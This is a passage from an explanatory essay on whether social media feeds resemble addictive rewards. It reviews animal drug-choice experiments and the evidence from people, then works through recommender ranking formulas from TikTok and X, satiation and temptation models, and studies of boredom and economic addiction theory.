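All of these animals could either take the reward or go without, and had little else to do. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* notes that most addiction experiments are designed this way, and that the great majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have other options.

The best-known demonstration is *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007). Rats could press one lever for an intravenous dose of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. The rats weren't hungry or thirsty, and saccharin has no calories, but 94% of them preferred the sweet water.

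Lenoir and colleagues tried several ways to reverse this preference. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the level that causes convulsions, and the rats still preferred saccharin. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, so that it came later than the effects of the cocaine, and the preference weakened only slightly. They also let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. These rats' intake rose from 7 to 26 milligrams a day, and such escalation is a standard sign of addiction in rats. When offered saccharin, they also came to prefer it within days.

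In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues pooled five years of such experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine, and even among the heaviest past users the share stayed below 15%. If the drug gained value with every dose, as in Redish's model, we would expect a clearer rise with past use. The few rats that preferred cocaine differed in kind from the rest, and three of them kept choosing it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

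Cantin and colleagues found that the other rats chose sweet water and cocaine equally often when sweet water required about eight times as many presses, and almost all of them switched to cocaine when sweet water required 16 times as many. An animal can therefore spend most of its time on a reward it values little if the better one takes enough effort to get.

The same experiments show that how hard a rat works for a reward can be a misleading measure of how much it values the reward. When each further reward required more presses than the last, 29 rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. Yet all but five preferred the sweet water when they had to choose. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it is a stimulant, so each dose makes a rat more active and more likely to press again. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward, the extra effort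 for cocaine disappeared.

Rats also preferred a companion to a drug in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro et al., 2018). *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (Nader, 2021) describes the procedure, in which one lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin and the other opened a sliding door for 60 seconds with a partner. The rats chose the partner almost every time, across drug doses, housing conditions and measures of how addicted they were, but delaying the partner or punishing the choice of it weakened this preference.

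Choosing the partner also seemed to affect later craving. Rats that lose access to a drug often seek it more after several weeks than on the first day without it. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that rats whose methamphetamine was taken away showed this increase on days 15 and 45, but rats that had given it up for a partner did not.

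Social contact can reduce drug seeking even when it is no longer available. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, put male rats with two young rats for half an hour before exposing them to cues for cocaine or heroin. These rats sought the drug less than rats that had spent the half hour alone. Toy rats and anaesthetised rats had no such effect. The researchers also recorded 380 dopamine neurons. Of these, 22% responded only to cocaine seeking, 17% only to social contact and 9% to both, and the two specialised groups inhibited each other. If that is right, it is too simple to treat dopamine as one signal that any sufficiently strong reward can capture.

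### Heroin, alcohol and weak alternatives

These results don't hold for every drug or every alternative. In *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013), the share of rats that preferred heroin to sweet water grew with past heroin use to about half. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) found in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* that most rats preferred alcohol to a companion, but in the same laboratory's earlier screening of over 600 rats, few had preferred alcohol to saccharin.

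| Drug | Alternative | Rats that preferred the drug | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine | Sweet water | 9% (under 15% after the heaviest use) | Cantin and colleagues |
| Heroin | Sweet water | 11%, rising to 51% after the heaviest use | *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* |
| Alcohol | Sweet water | About 15% | Augier and colleagues |
| Alcohol | A companion | 28 of 32 | Augier and colleagues |

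The rats in the alcohol experiments kept choosing alcohol until it took 10 to 16 times as many presses as the companion. This may be because they placed little value on company, since rats that lived in groups pressed only occasionally for more of it. Keeping rats alone for weeks made them work harder for a companion, but they still chose alcohol about 96% of the time. Augier and colleagues suggest that alcohol may interact with social reward in a specific way.

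The heroin result is the best evidence here that a drug can displace other rewards with repeated use, but about half of the heaviest users still preferred sweet water.

*Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020) gives reason to doubt that rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine is a sensible decision. Twenty rats learned to choose between the two, and the researchers then devalued saccharin for half of them. They first let those rats drink as much of it as they liked for 30 minutes. Later, they paired it with a drug that made the rats ill, after which the rats drank very little of it. After each procedure, the researchers tested all the rats with both levers present but no rewards. The rats with devalued saccharin pressed the saccharin lever as much as the other rats did.

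By the usual test, then, the healthy choice was a habit. The rats in Cantin's experiments did respond to changes in the effort required for a reward, even within a session, so this kind of choice can be sensitive to effort but not to a drop in the reward's value. Since the healthy choice also failed the devaluation test, failing it is not a sign of compulsion or harm. A person who reaches for a book every night without thinking about how good it is would also fail.

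### Soldiers, patients and payments

Evidence from people also suggests that surroundings affect drug use, though it is less controlled. The sociologist Lee Robins followed up American soldiers who had used heroin in Vietnam. According to Cantin and colleagues, she found that about 90% of regular users, some of whom had become physically dependent, quit easily after they came home and stayed off it. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and easy to get, and the soldiers had few other ways to make life there bearable.

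This is strong evidence that heavy use and physical dependence need not lead to lasting compulsion, but weaker evidence about why, because going home changed several things at once. It removed the stress of war and the places and people the men associated with heroin, and gave them back their families and jobs. About 10% continued to use heroin, and a follow-up of this kind can't show whether these men were more vulnerable or had come home to worse circumstances.

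Cantin and colleagues also cite surveys in which 12 to 16% of people who had tried cocaine became addicted. They point out that this doesn't prove the rest were resilient, because many may never have used much of it. Patients with Parkinson's disease are a useful comparison because they take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine for years, whether or not they find them rewarding. Fewer than 10% come to take too much despite severe side effects. However, these drugs act slowly, so they poorly imitate the brief bursts of dopamine that a laser produces.

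Contingency management offers patients an alternative to the drug by giving them money or vouchers when tests show that they haven't taken it. The payment makes abstinence worth more without changing the drug's effect on the brain. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on addiction, connects this treatment to the rat experiments because both address how drugs displace other rewards. The partial success of voucher programmes, which Redish tried to explain with his model, is evidence that many people with addictions can respond to an immediate and reliable alternative.

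They may still have been addicted, since Robinson and Berridge's weaker definition of compulsion allows for people who often resist. In a laboratory study that Cantin and colleagues cite, people with a diagnosis of cocaine dependence chose cocaine over money more often than long-term users without that diagnosis, however much money was offered.

Money may not be the best alternative to drugs for everyone. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining payments with rewards that patients find meaningful in themselves, such as relationships, and cites rats choosing companions over cocaine as support. The proposal is a hypothesis, and Augier's results with alcohol are a reason to test it separately for each drug.

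### From the cage to the feed

The self-stimulation results don't show that feeds fail to satiate. A laser activates the mouse's dopamine neurons directly, so the reward doesn't depend on what the mouse sees or hears. The reward from a video depends on what the user sees, remembers and likes, and any of these can make the video boring. Even direct stimulation satiated at some of the brain sites Olds tested.

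The distinction between non-satiation and compulsion also applies to feeds, because it doesn't depend on how the reward reaches the brain. If researchers found that people scroll as eagerly in the second hour as in the first, that wouldn't show that the scrolling was compulsive, since Rossi's mice didn't satiate either and could still stop.

The punishment experiments are harder to apply to feeds because the shocks came with the reward or immediately after it, whereas someone who scrolls until two in the morning feels the effects the next day. People often give too little weight to delayed harms, so a user could keep losing sleep without the unusual resistance to punishment that Yang and Pascoli found in their mice. That could still be a self-control problem, but a different one, and a reminder at midnight might help more with it.

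The choice experiments suggest another way a feed could hold people without being especially rewarding. Rats chose cocaine over sweet water when the sweet water took many times more effort to get, and they chose companions less often when the companions were delayed. A feed is available within seconds with almost no effort, while seeing a friend may take a week to arrange. Someone might therefore spend every evening on a feed they value less than seeing the friend. This could not be inferred from their hours of use, just as the rats' preferences could not be inferred from how much they pressed for cocaine when nothing else was available.

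The share of rodents that became compulsive, whether 9% or 23%, is no reason to expect the same share among users. But in nearly all of these experiments, the animals differed sharply after the same exposure. If people do too, a study that reports only the average effect of a feed could miss a minority who can't easily stop.

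## How can a recommender system supply a reward that does not run out?

A recommender system controls only which item comes next. If a feed stays rewarding through an evening, that must be because the system keeps finding items the user still wants to see, which depends heavily on the rule that picks them.

### TikTok's ranking formula

In December 2021, The New York Times reported on a leaked document called "TikTok Algo 101", which explained the app's recommender to less technical employees. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, according to Gizmodo, which reprinted its formula for scoring a video:

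score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The Times didn't define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* suggests that P is the predicted probability that this user will like, comment on or play the video, E is the estimated time they will spend watching it, and V is how much the company values each of those outcomes. The system shows the user the videos with the highest scores. The document calls the formula "highly simplified" but says the real one follows the same logic.

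The V values aren't public, so this example assumes that TikTok assigns 5 to a like, 10 to a comment, 1 to a play and 0.1 to each second of viewing. The system compares a 20-second clip of a dog failing to catch a biscuit with a four-minute video about repairing a bicycle wheel.

| | Dog clip: prediction | Dog clip: points | Bicycle video: prediction | Bicycle video: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
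| Like | 10% | 0.50 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Comment | 1% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Viewing time | 18 seconds | 1.80 | 40 seconds | 4.00 |
| Play | 95% | 0.95 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Score | | 3.35 | | 5.10 |

The bicycle video scores higher, even though the user is less likely to play it or like it, because its expected viewing time is longer. If TikTok valued a second of viewing at 0.01 instead, the dog clip would score higher, by 1.73 to 1.50.

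This formula has no term for the time of day or for how long the user has been watching, so if the predictions are the same at midnight, the bicycle video still scores 5.10. The predictions may well change, since a tired user skips more videos and the system may learn from that. But if every prediction halved, the scores would be 2.55 and 1.68, and the bicycle video would still come first. A ranking only compares videos with one another, and this one has no minimum score below which the feed ends.

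According to Gizmodo, TikTok optimises for whether users come back and how long they stay, ultimately to add daily active users. Its formula scores single videos instead because one video's effect on those goals is hard to measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms rank by engagement because they get immediate feedback on every item but have no good way to connect one choice of item to its long-term effect.

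### What X has disclosed

X has published much more. In 2023, X, then called Twitter, became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* On 13 August 2026, it added the working weights of its current system to its public code, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

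*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, describes a model that makes about sixty predictions for each post and a system that combines them into one weighted score, as LinkedIn's does. In the August version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, reporting the post −234, and each second of viewing 0.004. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the user will take the action, so rare actions need large weights to make any difference. X keeps adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that a like later had a weight of 0.708, and that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

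X's system includes something like satiation. When several posts by one author are ranked together, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. These figures match the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by that author already ranked. Another step penalises posts that are too similar to each other.

But these discounts only change which post comes next. The walk-through mentions no discount for time already spent on the app. When a post's predicted drawbacks outweigh its attractions, this step gives it a score just above zero, which ranks it below the better posts without removing it. The predictions draw on the user's recent activity, so they could shift during an evening, but if they all fell together, the order would stay much the same, as with TikTok's formula.

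### How variety counteracts satiation

TikTok's document also explains why the app varies what it shows. A user who keeps getting one kind of video, even a kind he likes, "would quickly get bored and close the app", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021). To prevent this, the app may insert a "forced recommendation" of something new.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, the model in which users tire of each kind of item and recover during a break from it, makes it possible to calculate how much variety helps. Each kind of video has its own satiation level s. At every step, that level changes by the rule

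s_t = γ(s_{t−1} + u_{t−1})

where u is 1 if the system showed that kind at the previous step and 0 if it didn't. The retention factor γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. (Learning theorists use the same letter for the discount factor, which is unrelated.) The reward from showing the kind at step t is

μ_t = b − λs_t

where b is the reward when the user is fresh and λ is the penalty for each unit of satiation.

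With a base reward of 1, a penalty of 0.5 and a retention factor of 0.5, showing only cooking videos gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5. Satiation levels off at 1, where each new video adds as much satiation as wears off between videos.

If the system rotates five equally good kinds of video, most of the satiation from one cooking video wears off before the next. The satiation level just before each showing approaches γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵), or 0.032, so the reward approaches 1 − 0.5 × 0.032, or about 0.98.

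How many kinds the system needs to keep the reward this high depends on how fast people recover:

| Kinds in rotation | Reward per video, γ = 0.5 | Reward per video, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | −3.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | −1.13 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 33 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A negative reward can mean that the user would rather see nothing. When users recover slowly from satiation, it takes 33 kinds of content to do as well as five do when they recover quickly. A platform with millions of videos can offer 33 kinds far more easily than a television channel can.

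The model's main theorem covers kinds that have the same base reward, penalty and retention, with no random variation. In that case, no strategy does better than showing whichever kind is most rewarding at that moment, and this produces the rotation automatically. A recommender therefore needs no long-term plan to keep people watching. It only has to rank by the user's likely response now, provided its predictions fall when the user gets bored with something. The model assumes that people satiate in this way, which has some support from research on consumers.

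When the kinds differ, planning ahead can do better. Suppose the system has three places to fill and can choose between a favourite kind, with a base reward of 1.75, and a lesser kind, with a base reward of 1. The retention factor is 0.5 and the penalty is 1. Showing the favourite three times yields 1.75 + 1.25 + 1, or 4. Putting the lesser kind in the middle yields 1.75 + 1 + 1.5, or 4.25, because the favourite's reward has time to recover. This may be part of the reason for TikTok's forced recommendations, though a platform also has to show people unfamiliar things to find out whether they like them.

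The model's user never leaves and never tires of videos in general, and both omissions matter a great deal in a long session. Suppose every video, whatever its kind, also adds to a general weariness with a retention factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.005 per unit. One video has a tiny effect, but over several hundred videos the weariness approaches 99 units and takes 0.495 off every reward, so the five-kind rotation yields about 0.49 per video instead of 0.98. Rotation can't reduce this weariness, because every video adds to it. How much people tire of scrolling itself has to be measured.

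Even if variety worked perfectly, it would sustain the user's appetite within a session, but the value of a video would stop rising once the user had learned to expect a reward of 0.98. For Redish's simulated cocaine users, the learned value of the drug kept growing.

### Is a feed like a slot machine?

People often compare scrolling to playing a slot machine because both deliver rewards unpredictably. Psychologists call this variable-ratio reward, meaning that the number of responses needed to get a reward varies around a fixed average. A rat might get a pellet after two lever presses, then after nine, then after four. Someone swiping through videos might likewise find a good one after two swipes and the next after nine more.

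Suppose one video in five is worth 5 to the user and the rest are worth nothing, for an average of 1. Once the user has learned that average, each good video produces an error of +4 and each of the four dull ones produces an error of −1, so the errors cancel out, as they did for visits worth either 0 or 2. They would also cancel out if good videos were rarer and more valuable. If one video in a hundred were worth 100, the errors would be +99 once and −1 ninety-nine times. Even if the user's learning rate were four times as high for good videos as for dull ones, the learned value would still settle, at 2.5 in the first example.

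However, unpredictability might hold people in other ways, such as by making a bad feed harder to recognise. If every video had been good so far, a single dull one would suggest that something had changed. But if one in five is normally good, ten dull videos in a row will occur by chance 11% of the time, and if one in twenty is good, 60% of the time. Rates this low are realistic. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and at a little over 5% on TikTok, although people enjoy many videos without liking or commenting on them. A user could therefore scroll for a long time before having much evidence that tonight's feed is worse than usual. Animals that have learned to work for occasional rewards also tend to persist longer when the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

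It may also deprive people of a good moment to stop. The chance that the next video is good is one in five whether the last one was a hit or the tenth miss in a row, so the user always has as much reason to swipe again as before. The user stops only when something else changes, such as their boredom, their tiredness or the time. More speculatively, the burst of dopamine from an occasional good video might briefly renew the user's desire to keep watching, even if their long-run estimate does not change.

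None of this is compulsive in itself. Fish come at random, so an angler who waits through two quiet hours is behaving sensibly if the fishing is good on average.

The comparison with slot machines also breaks down because a recommender is designed to predict what the user wants, so its dull videos are mostly mistakes. The maker of a slot machine sets the odds and needs most plays to lose. Neither TikTok's simplified formula nor the walk-through of X's code includes a bonus for unpredictability. X's ranking model also scores every post without regard to the other candidates, so it can't place a dull post before a good one for effect (though later steps do reorder posts for variety and advertising). Someone who refreshes X's feed within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool, so the new feed often looks much like the old one, which makes refreshing less like playing a slot machine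 again.

### When people choose what they don't want

So far, the calculations have treated whatever keeps someone watching as a benefit to that person. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop that assumption. In their model every item has an enrichment u, its real value to the user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

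λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is now the weight the user gives to enrichment. The options include one outside the platform, such as sleeping or studying. Take a user who puts a weight of 0.3 on enrichment late at night:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prank clip | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Episode of a history series | 7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Going to bed | 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Four-hour documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |

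If the platform shows all three videos, the user watches the prank clip and gets 2, when going to bed would have given them 6. A recommender that learns only from choices will rank the clip highest. Recommending only the documentary, the most enriching video, wouldn't help much either, because the user would go to bed. The best single recommendation is the history episode, which is tempting enough that the user watches it instead of going to bed, and it gives them 7. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

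Anwar and colleagues assume a gap between what people choose and what benefits them. They give each item two separate qualities, enrichment and temptation, and let temptation influence the choice. They also assume that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. Under these assumptions, they prove that a platform maximises the enrichment users actually get by recommending in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user will do something else. The proof requires the platform to know everything except which outside option the user has at that moment.

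Anwar and colleagues then tested a practical version of the method on simulated data and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, where it outperformed recommenders that ignored temptation. These tests are evidence that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they are much weaker evidence that people behave that way. The researchers also say that their results apply better to YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch, than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

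Temptation doesn't fade in this model. A user can't watch the same item twice, but a new prank clip with a temptation of 9 is just as tempting after twenty others. Yet the user in the example is worse off after the first clip, before satiation could have any effect. Engagement and welfare can therefore diverge even if the reward satiates normally.

Satiation matters more to how long people stay, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled earlier. According to Anwar and colleagues, the earlier model divides the user into two selves and illustrates how people can be unable to leave highly tempting content even when they recognise that it has little long-term value.

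In a simplified model, suppose that after each video a user's impulsive self insists on another with probability p. Otherwise the forward-looking self, who would rather be asleep, closes the app. The average session is 1/(1 − p) videos long, which is 10 when p is 0.9 and 20 when p is 0.95. If every video leaves the forward-looking self worse off by one unit, a better ranking that raises p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both the engagement and the loss. The platform's records would show the longer sessions but not the loss, so they would look the same for a user who was glad to have watched all 20 videos.

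The long session depends on the impulse being equally strong after every video. If p started at 0.95 but fell by 0.05 with each further video, the average session would last about five videos instead of 20. A person with this self-control problem would still watch more than they wanted to, but satiation would limit the excess.

### Simulations in which both sides learn

In the models above, either the recommender or the user stays fixed. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user and a recommender that learn from each other. It extends *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, a 2025 simulation by largely the same group.

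The simulated user values each action by the formula

Q = βQ_MB + (1 − β)Q_MF

Q_MF is a habit-like estimate that the user learns from past rewards. Q_MB comes from planning, or working out where an action is likely to lead. The higher β is, the more the user plans. At each point the user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or take what the recommender offers. Brief use does little harm, but it has a 50% chance of becoming prolonged use, which can lead to a period of harmful aftereffects. The basic recommender chooses among four items. It gains 1 when the user accepts a recommendation, loses 1 when the user rejects it, and gives recent responses more weight than old ones.

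Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender that purely maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly came to choose short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Very few ended up mixing moderate use with healthy activities. (The paper's main purpose was to test a recommender that also discourages long sessions.)

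The same type of recommender had opposite effects on different users, which fits the sharp differences between animals in the punishment experiments. But the modellers decided which content was addictive and for whom. The simulation shows how such differences could affect users over time, but it doesn't measure how many real users belong in each group.

Both simulations model the user as an ordinary learner, without anything like Redish's dopamine surge. Addiction arises in them because harms arrive late and users rely on habit instead of planning. In the 2025 version, more users found the best policy when they gave planning more weight. When users could not reach the healthy state, and so never discovered it, the number of addicted users rose significantly, even among those who did some planning.

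That result depends on an unusually broad definition of addiction. The 2025 paper counted any user who didn't follow the best policy as addicted. That includes both a person who has never found out that they would enjoy their evenings more at a climbing club and one who knows it but still can't put the phone down. Livella and colleagues use a narrower definition, the excessive choice of short-term rewards, and note that it isn't a clinical diagnosis. But it still doesn't require the user to have tried to stop, so it could include people who haven't learned what they are missing. Better information might be enough to help them, but someone who knows and keeps scrolling would need something else.

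## Do people tire of a personalised feed?

Nearly every pleasure fades with repetition, an effect psychologists call hedonic decline. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) sorts its causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and self-reflection, such as a person's sense of how much they have already had. Perception and self-reflection probably matter most for a feed.

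### How fast enjoyment fades and returns

Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, reports that people can start to like a food less within a couple of minutes of eating it, long before digestion could have any effect. People tire of pictures quickly too. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes an experiment where people looked at paintings for three spells of 15 seconds. Their happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

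The time people take to recover from satiation varies widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, so seven days were enough to recover. But people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had barely recovered three weeks later. Feeds mostly avoid this problem because they seldom repeat an item. The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou doesn't recommend the same video twice, according to *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023). But people can still tire of a topic, a style or scrolling itself.

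Variety helps because people tire mainly of the particular thing they have just had. When they eat one food until they choose to stop, their liking for it falls much more than their liking for other foods. In one experiment that Redden cites, variety led people to eat over 40% more at a four-course meal.

People also tire of something more slowly when they remember less of what they have consumed, whether because of distraction or amnesia. People eating jellybeans tired of them more slowly when labels named the flavours, such as cherry or lemon, than when every label said "jellybean". Both effects should make people tire of a feed more slowly, since someone who has watched a hundred short videos on different subjects may remember few of them. But people tire sooner when they consume faster, and short videos go by quickly.

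These are averages, and people differ. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* groups people by whether their enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops soon after the start. Someone whose enjoyment of a feed stayed flat would have one less reason to stop.

### When similar videos make people want more

In *Down a Rabbit Hole* (2022), the marketing researchers Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif found that watching similar videos in a row can increase the desire to watch another, which they call the "rabbit hole effect". They also summarised the research in the NZ Herald. Their studies involved 6,445 students and working adults in the United States. In one, people watched either one music video or five, then chose between another music video and a work-related task. Those who had watched five were 10% more likely to choose another video. In a second study, everyone watched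 the same two videos, but the researchers told only half of them that both were "educational videos". This label made people 21% more likely to choose another related video.

Woolley and Sharif think that a run of similar videos brings the category to mind and immerses people in it, so they expect to enjoy more of the same. The effect seems short-lived. *Pictures, videos can send viewers down a 'rabbit hole'* (Fleischman, 2021) reports that people tended to choose something completely different when the researchers asked them again two days later. *The Psychology Behind Online Rabbit Holes* (Bawa and Pelaez-Martinez, 2023) reports that adverts unlike the videos also weakened the effect, and that it didn't appear with standalone short stories.

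The result with the label seems to contradict the one with jellybeans, where a shared label made people tire faster. But the jellybean experiment tracked enjoyment, while Woolley and Sharif mainly studied what people chose next and how much they expected to enjoy it. People are bad at predicting their own satiation. In one study Redden cites, people expected to like a yogurt less after eating it daily for a week, but came to like it more. Someone might likewise expect to enjoy a sixth cat video and be wrong. Two to five videos are also too few to show whether people would still want more after an hour.

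*WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) later tested similar recommendations over longer sessions. Thirty students used a purpose-built video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The recommendations beside each video came from the same category as that video on two of the days, and equally from five categories on the other two. With similar recommendations, the median student watched for 1,079 seconds per session instead of 700. Most of the increase came from students watching each video for longer (45 seconds instead of 34). The number of videos per session rose only from 23 to 25.

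The longer viewing fits the rabbit hole effect, but a simpler explanation is that it could reflect taste rather than a growing desire. A student who has clicked on a cooking video probably likes cooking videos, so a list of them suits that student better than a list where four in five are about something else. The students left the site at similar rates under both policies, after 2.5% of videos with similar recommendations and 3.0% with varied ones, though the daily minimum may have affected when they left.

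Evidence from Kuaishou suggests that too much similarity puts people off. *CIRS* (2022) analysed the viewing of 7,176 users and measured their satisfaction by how much of each video they watched and how long they spent in its comments. Satisfaction was lower when users had seen many videos with the same tag within an hour. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) tested a recommender on Kuaishou that accounts for this fatigue. The recommender showed fewer videos of the same category in a row, and viewing improved significantly among users who had already watched many similar videos.

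People's desire to keep watching may therefore rise over the first few similar videos and fall after many. That would also explain why TikTok's engineers worry about boredom even though Woolley and Sharif found that watching similar videos made people want more of them.

### Boredom that leads to more swiping

Variety doesn't always keep people interested, at least when they get it by switching videos partway through. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,223 people. In most, each person spent one short period with a single video or article and another in which they could switch or skip ahead. They then rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

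| Participants and material | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 231 students, predicting how they would feel | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| 159 students, switching between videos | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| 166 students, skipping within a video | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| 174 students, using YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| 178 adults, switching between articles | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 175 adults, switching between videos | 2.38 | 2.40 |

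Students expected switching to relieve boredom, but it made them slightly more bored. The two older, more varied samples of adults showed no overall difference in boredom, but people in both were more bored in whichever period came second. Tiredness may explain this, although Tam and Inzlicht saw no similar increase in their pilot tests. The researchers suggest that people who had already been free to switch felt they were missing out when they had to stick with one video.

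Only the YouTube experiment used a personalised service. In the others, the researchers chose videos or articles that were about equally interesting, so switching couldn't lead to anything much better. On YouTube, the increase in boredom was small and satisfaction was almost the same in both periods (5.19 and 5.17).

The first of the seven experiments may matter more for feeds. In it, 140 adults spent ten minutes with a set of interesting videos and ten with a set of boring ones. The median person skipped to the next video four times in the interesting set and eight times in the boring one. Bored users may therefore swipe instead of putting the phone down. Participants had to stay for the full ten minutes, though, so the experiment can't show how many would have left. If many bored users do keep swiping, a long session would be poor evidence that a feed had stayed enjoyable.

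### Past viewing as a stock

So far, past viewing has mostly counted as a reason to stop. In the economic theory of addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out in 1988, past consumption makes people want to consume more now. It builds up a stock S, which changes from one period to the next by the rule

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + C_t

where C is the amount consumed and δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period. Suppose someone watches videos for an hour every evening and a fifth of the stock fades each day. The stock climbs towards 5. After two weeks without videos, it falls to 0.22.

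A larger stock of past consumption raises the benefit of consuming a little more, which economists call reinforcement. It can also lower overall well-being, which they call tolerance. A heavy smoker may feel worse than a non-smoker most of the day and still gain more from the next cigarette.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* uses almost the same rule for satiation, except that its stock lowers the reward. Both rules could apply to one person. A stock that fades within hours might make them tired of videos tonight, while another that fades over weeks makes them keener on videos in general.

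Becker and Murphy's consumer is also rational, and takes into account that smoking today will increase the craving tomorrow. Such a person could be addicted in the economists' sense without acting against their own goals, so the theory doesn't by itself describe compulsive use. To describe that, economists add self-control problems. Nicotine users often want to quit in the future but can't resist in the present, according to the US think tank Brookings (2026). Giving in increases use now, which increases use later. Economists call this effect of past use "habit formation", though it need not involve habit in the psychologists' sense.

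### A test on viewing records

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a version of this theory to the records of 10,000 volunteers on one short-video platform and 1,411 users of Kuaishou. They started a new session whenever a user paused for more than an hour. For each video, they modelled the user's benefit as

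p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

plus random error. Here p is the predicted probability that the user clicks on the video plus the fraction of it they watched. C is the viewing time t for that video on a logarithmic scale, log₁₀(1 + t). T is the stock, a discounted sum of C over the earlier videos in the session. The coefficient a is the initial benefit of watching, b measures how fast further watching loses value, and w measures how much earlier viewing adds to the benefit. Xu and colleagues treat w as the strength of addiction.

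Xu and colleagues found a positive w in both groups. The benefit rose with viewing time, peaked at 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 for the Kuaishou users, and then fell. They call the rise an "addiction phase" and the fall a "recovery phase", and conclude that the pattern resembles substance abuse. The same method showed almost no such pattern for shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. On a service that mixes formats, the benefit rose for about 30 seconds with text and two to three minutes with video.

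This reading has several problems. One is that viewing time enters both sides of the equation, through the fraction watched on the left and C on the right. Suppose a user watches all of a 20-second clip and then six minutes of a ten-minute video. The fraction watched drops from 1 to 0.6, which lowers p, although the user watched the second video for 18 times as long. Longer videos could therefore produce a falling curve even if nobody was getting tired.

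The same overlap makes w hard to interpret. If two users spend 30 seconds on a video, their values of p can differ only because of the predicted click or the video's length. A positive w might mean only that people who had already watched more were watching shorter videos.

The stock also depends almost entirely on the last video or two. Xu and colleagues set the discount to 0.9, so only a tenth of the stock carries over from one video to the next. If someone watches every video for the same time, the stock reaches 90% of its maximum after one video and 99% after two. It is therefore almost the same after two minutes of watching as after two hours. It also resets to zero each session, so it can't represent a dependence that builds up over weeks.

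Nor does the downturn come from the stock. The benefit of watching a little more of the current video is proportional to

a − bC + wT

With no earlier viewing, this reaches zero when C equals a/b, the ratio Xu and colleagues use for the length of the addiction phase. A positive w can only delay that point. The fall comes entirely from b, which they describe as a satiation effect. When they tried other discounts, a/b hardly changed, as one would expect if the stock had little effect on it.

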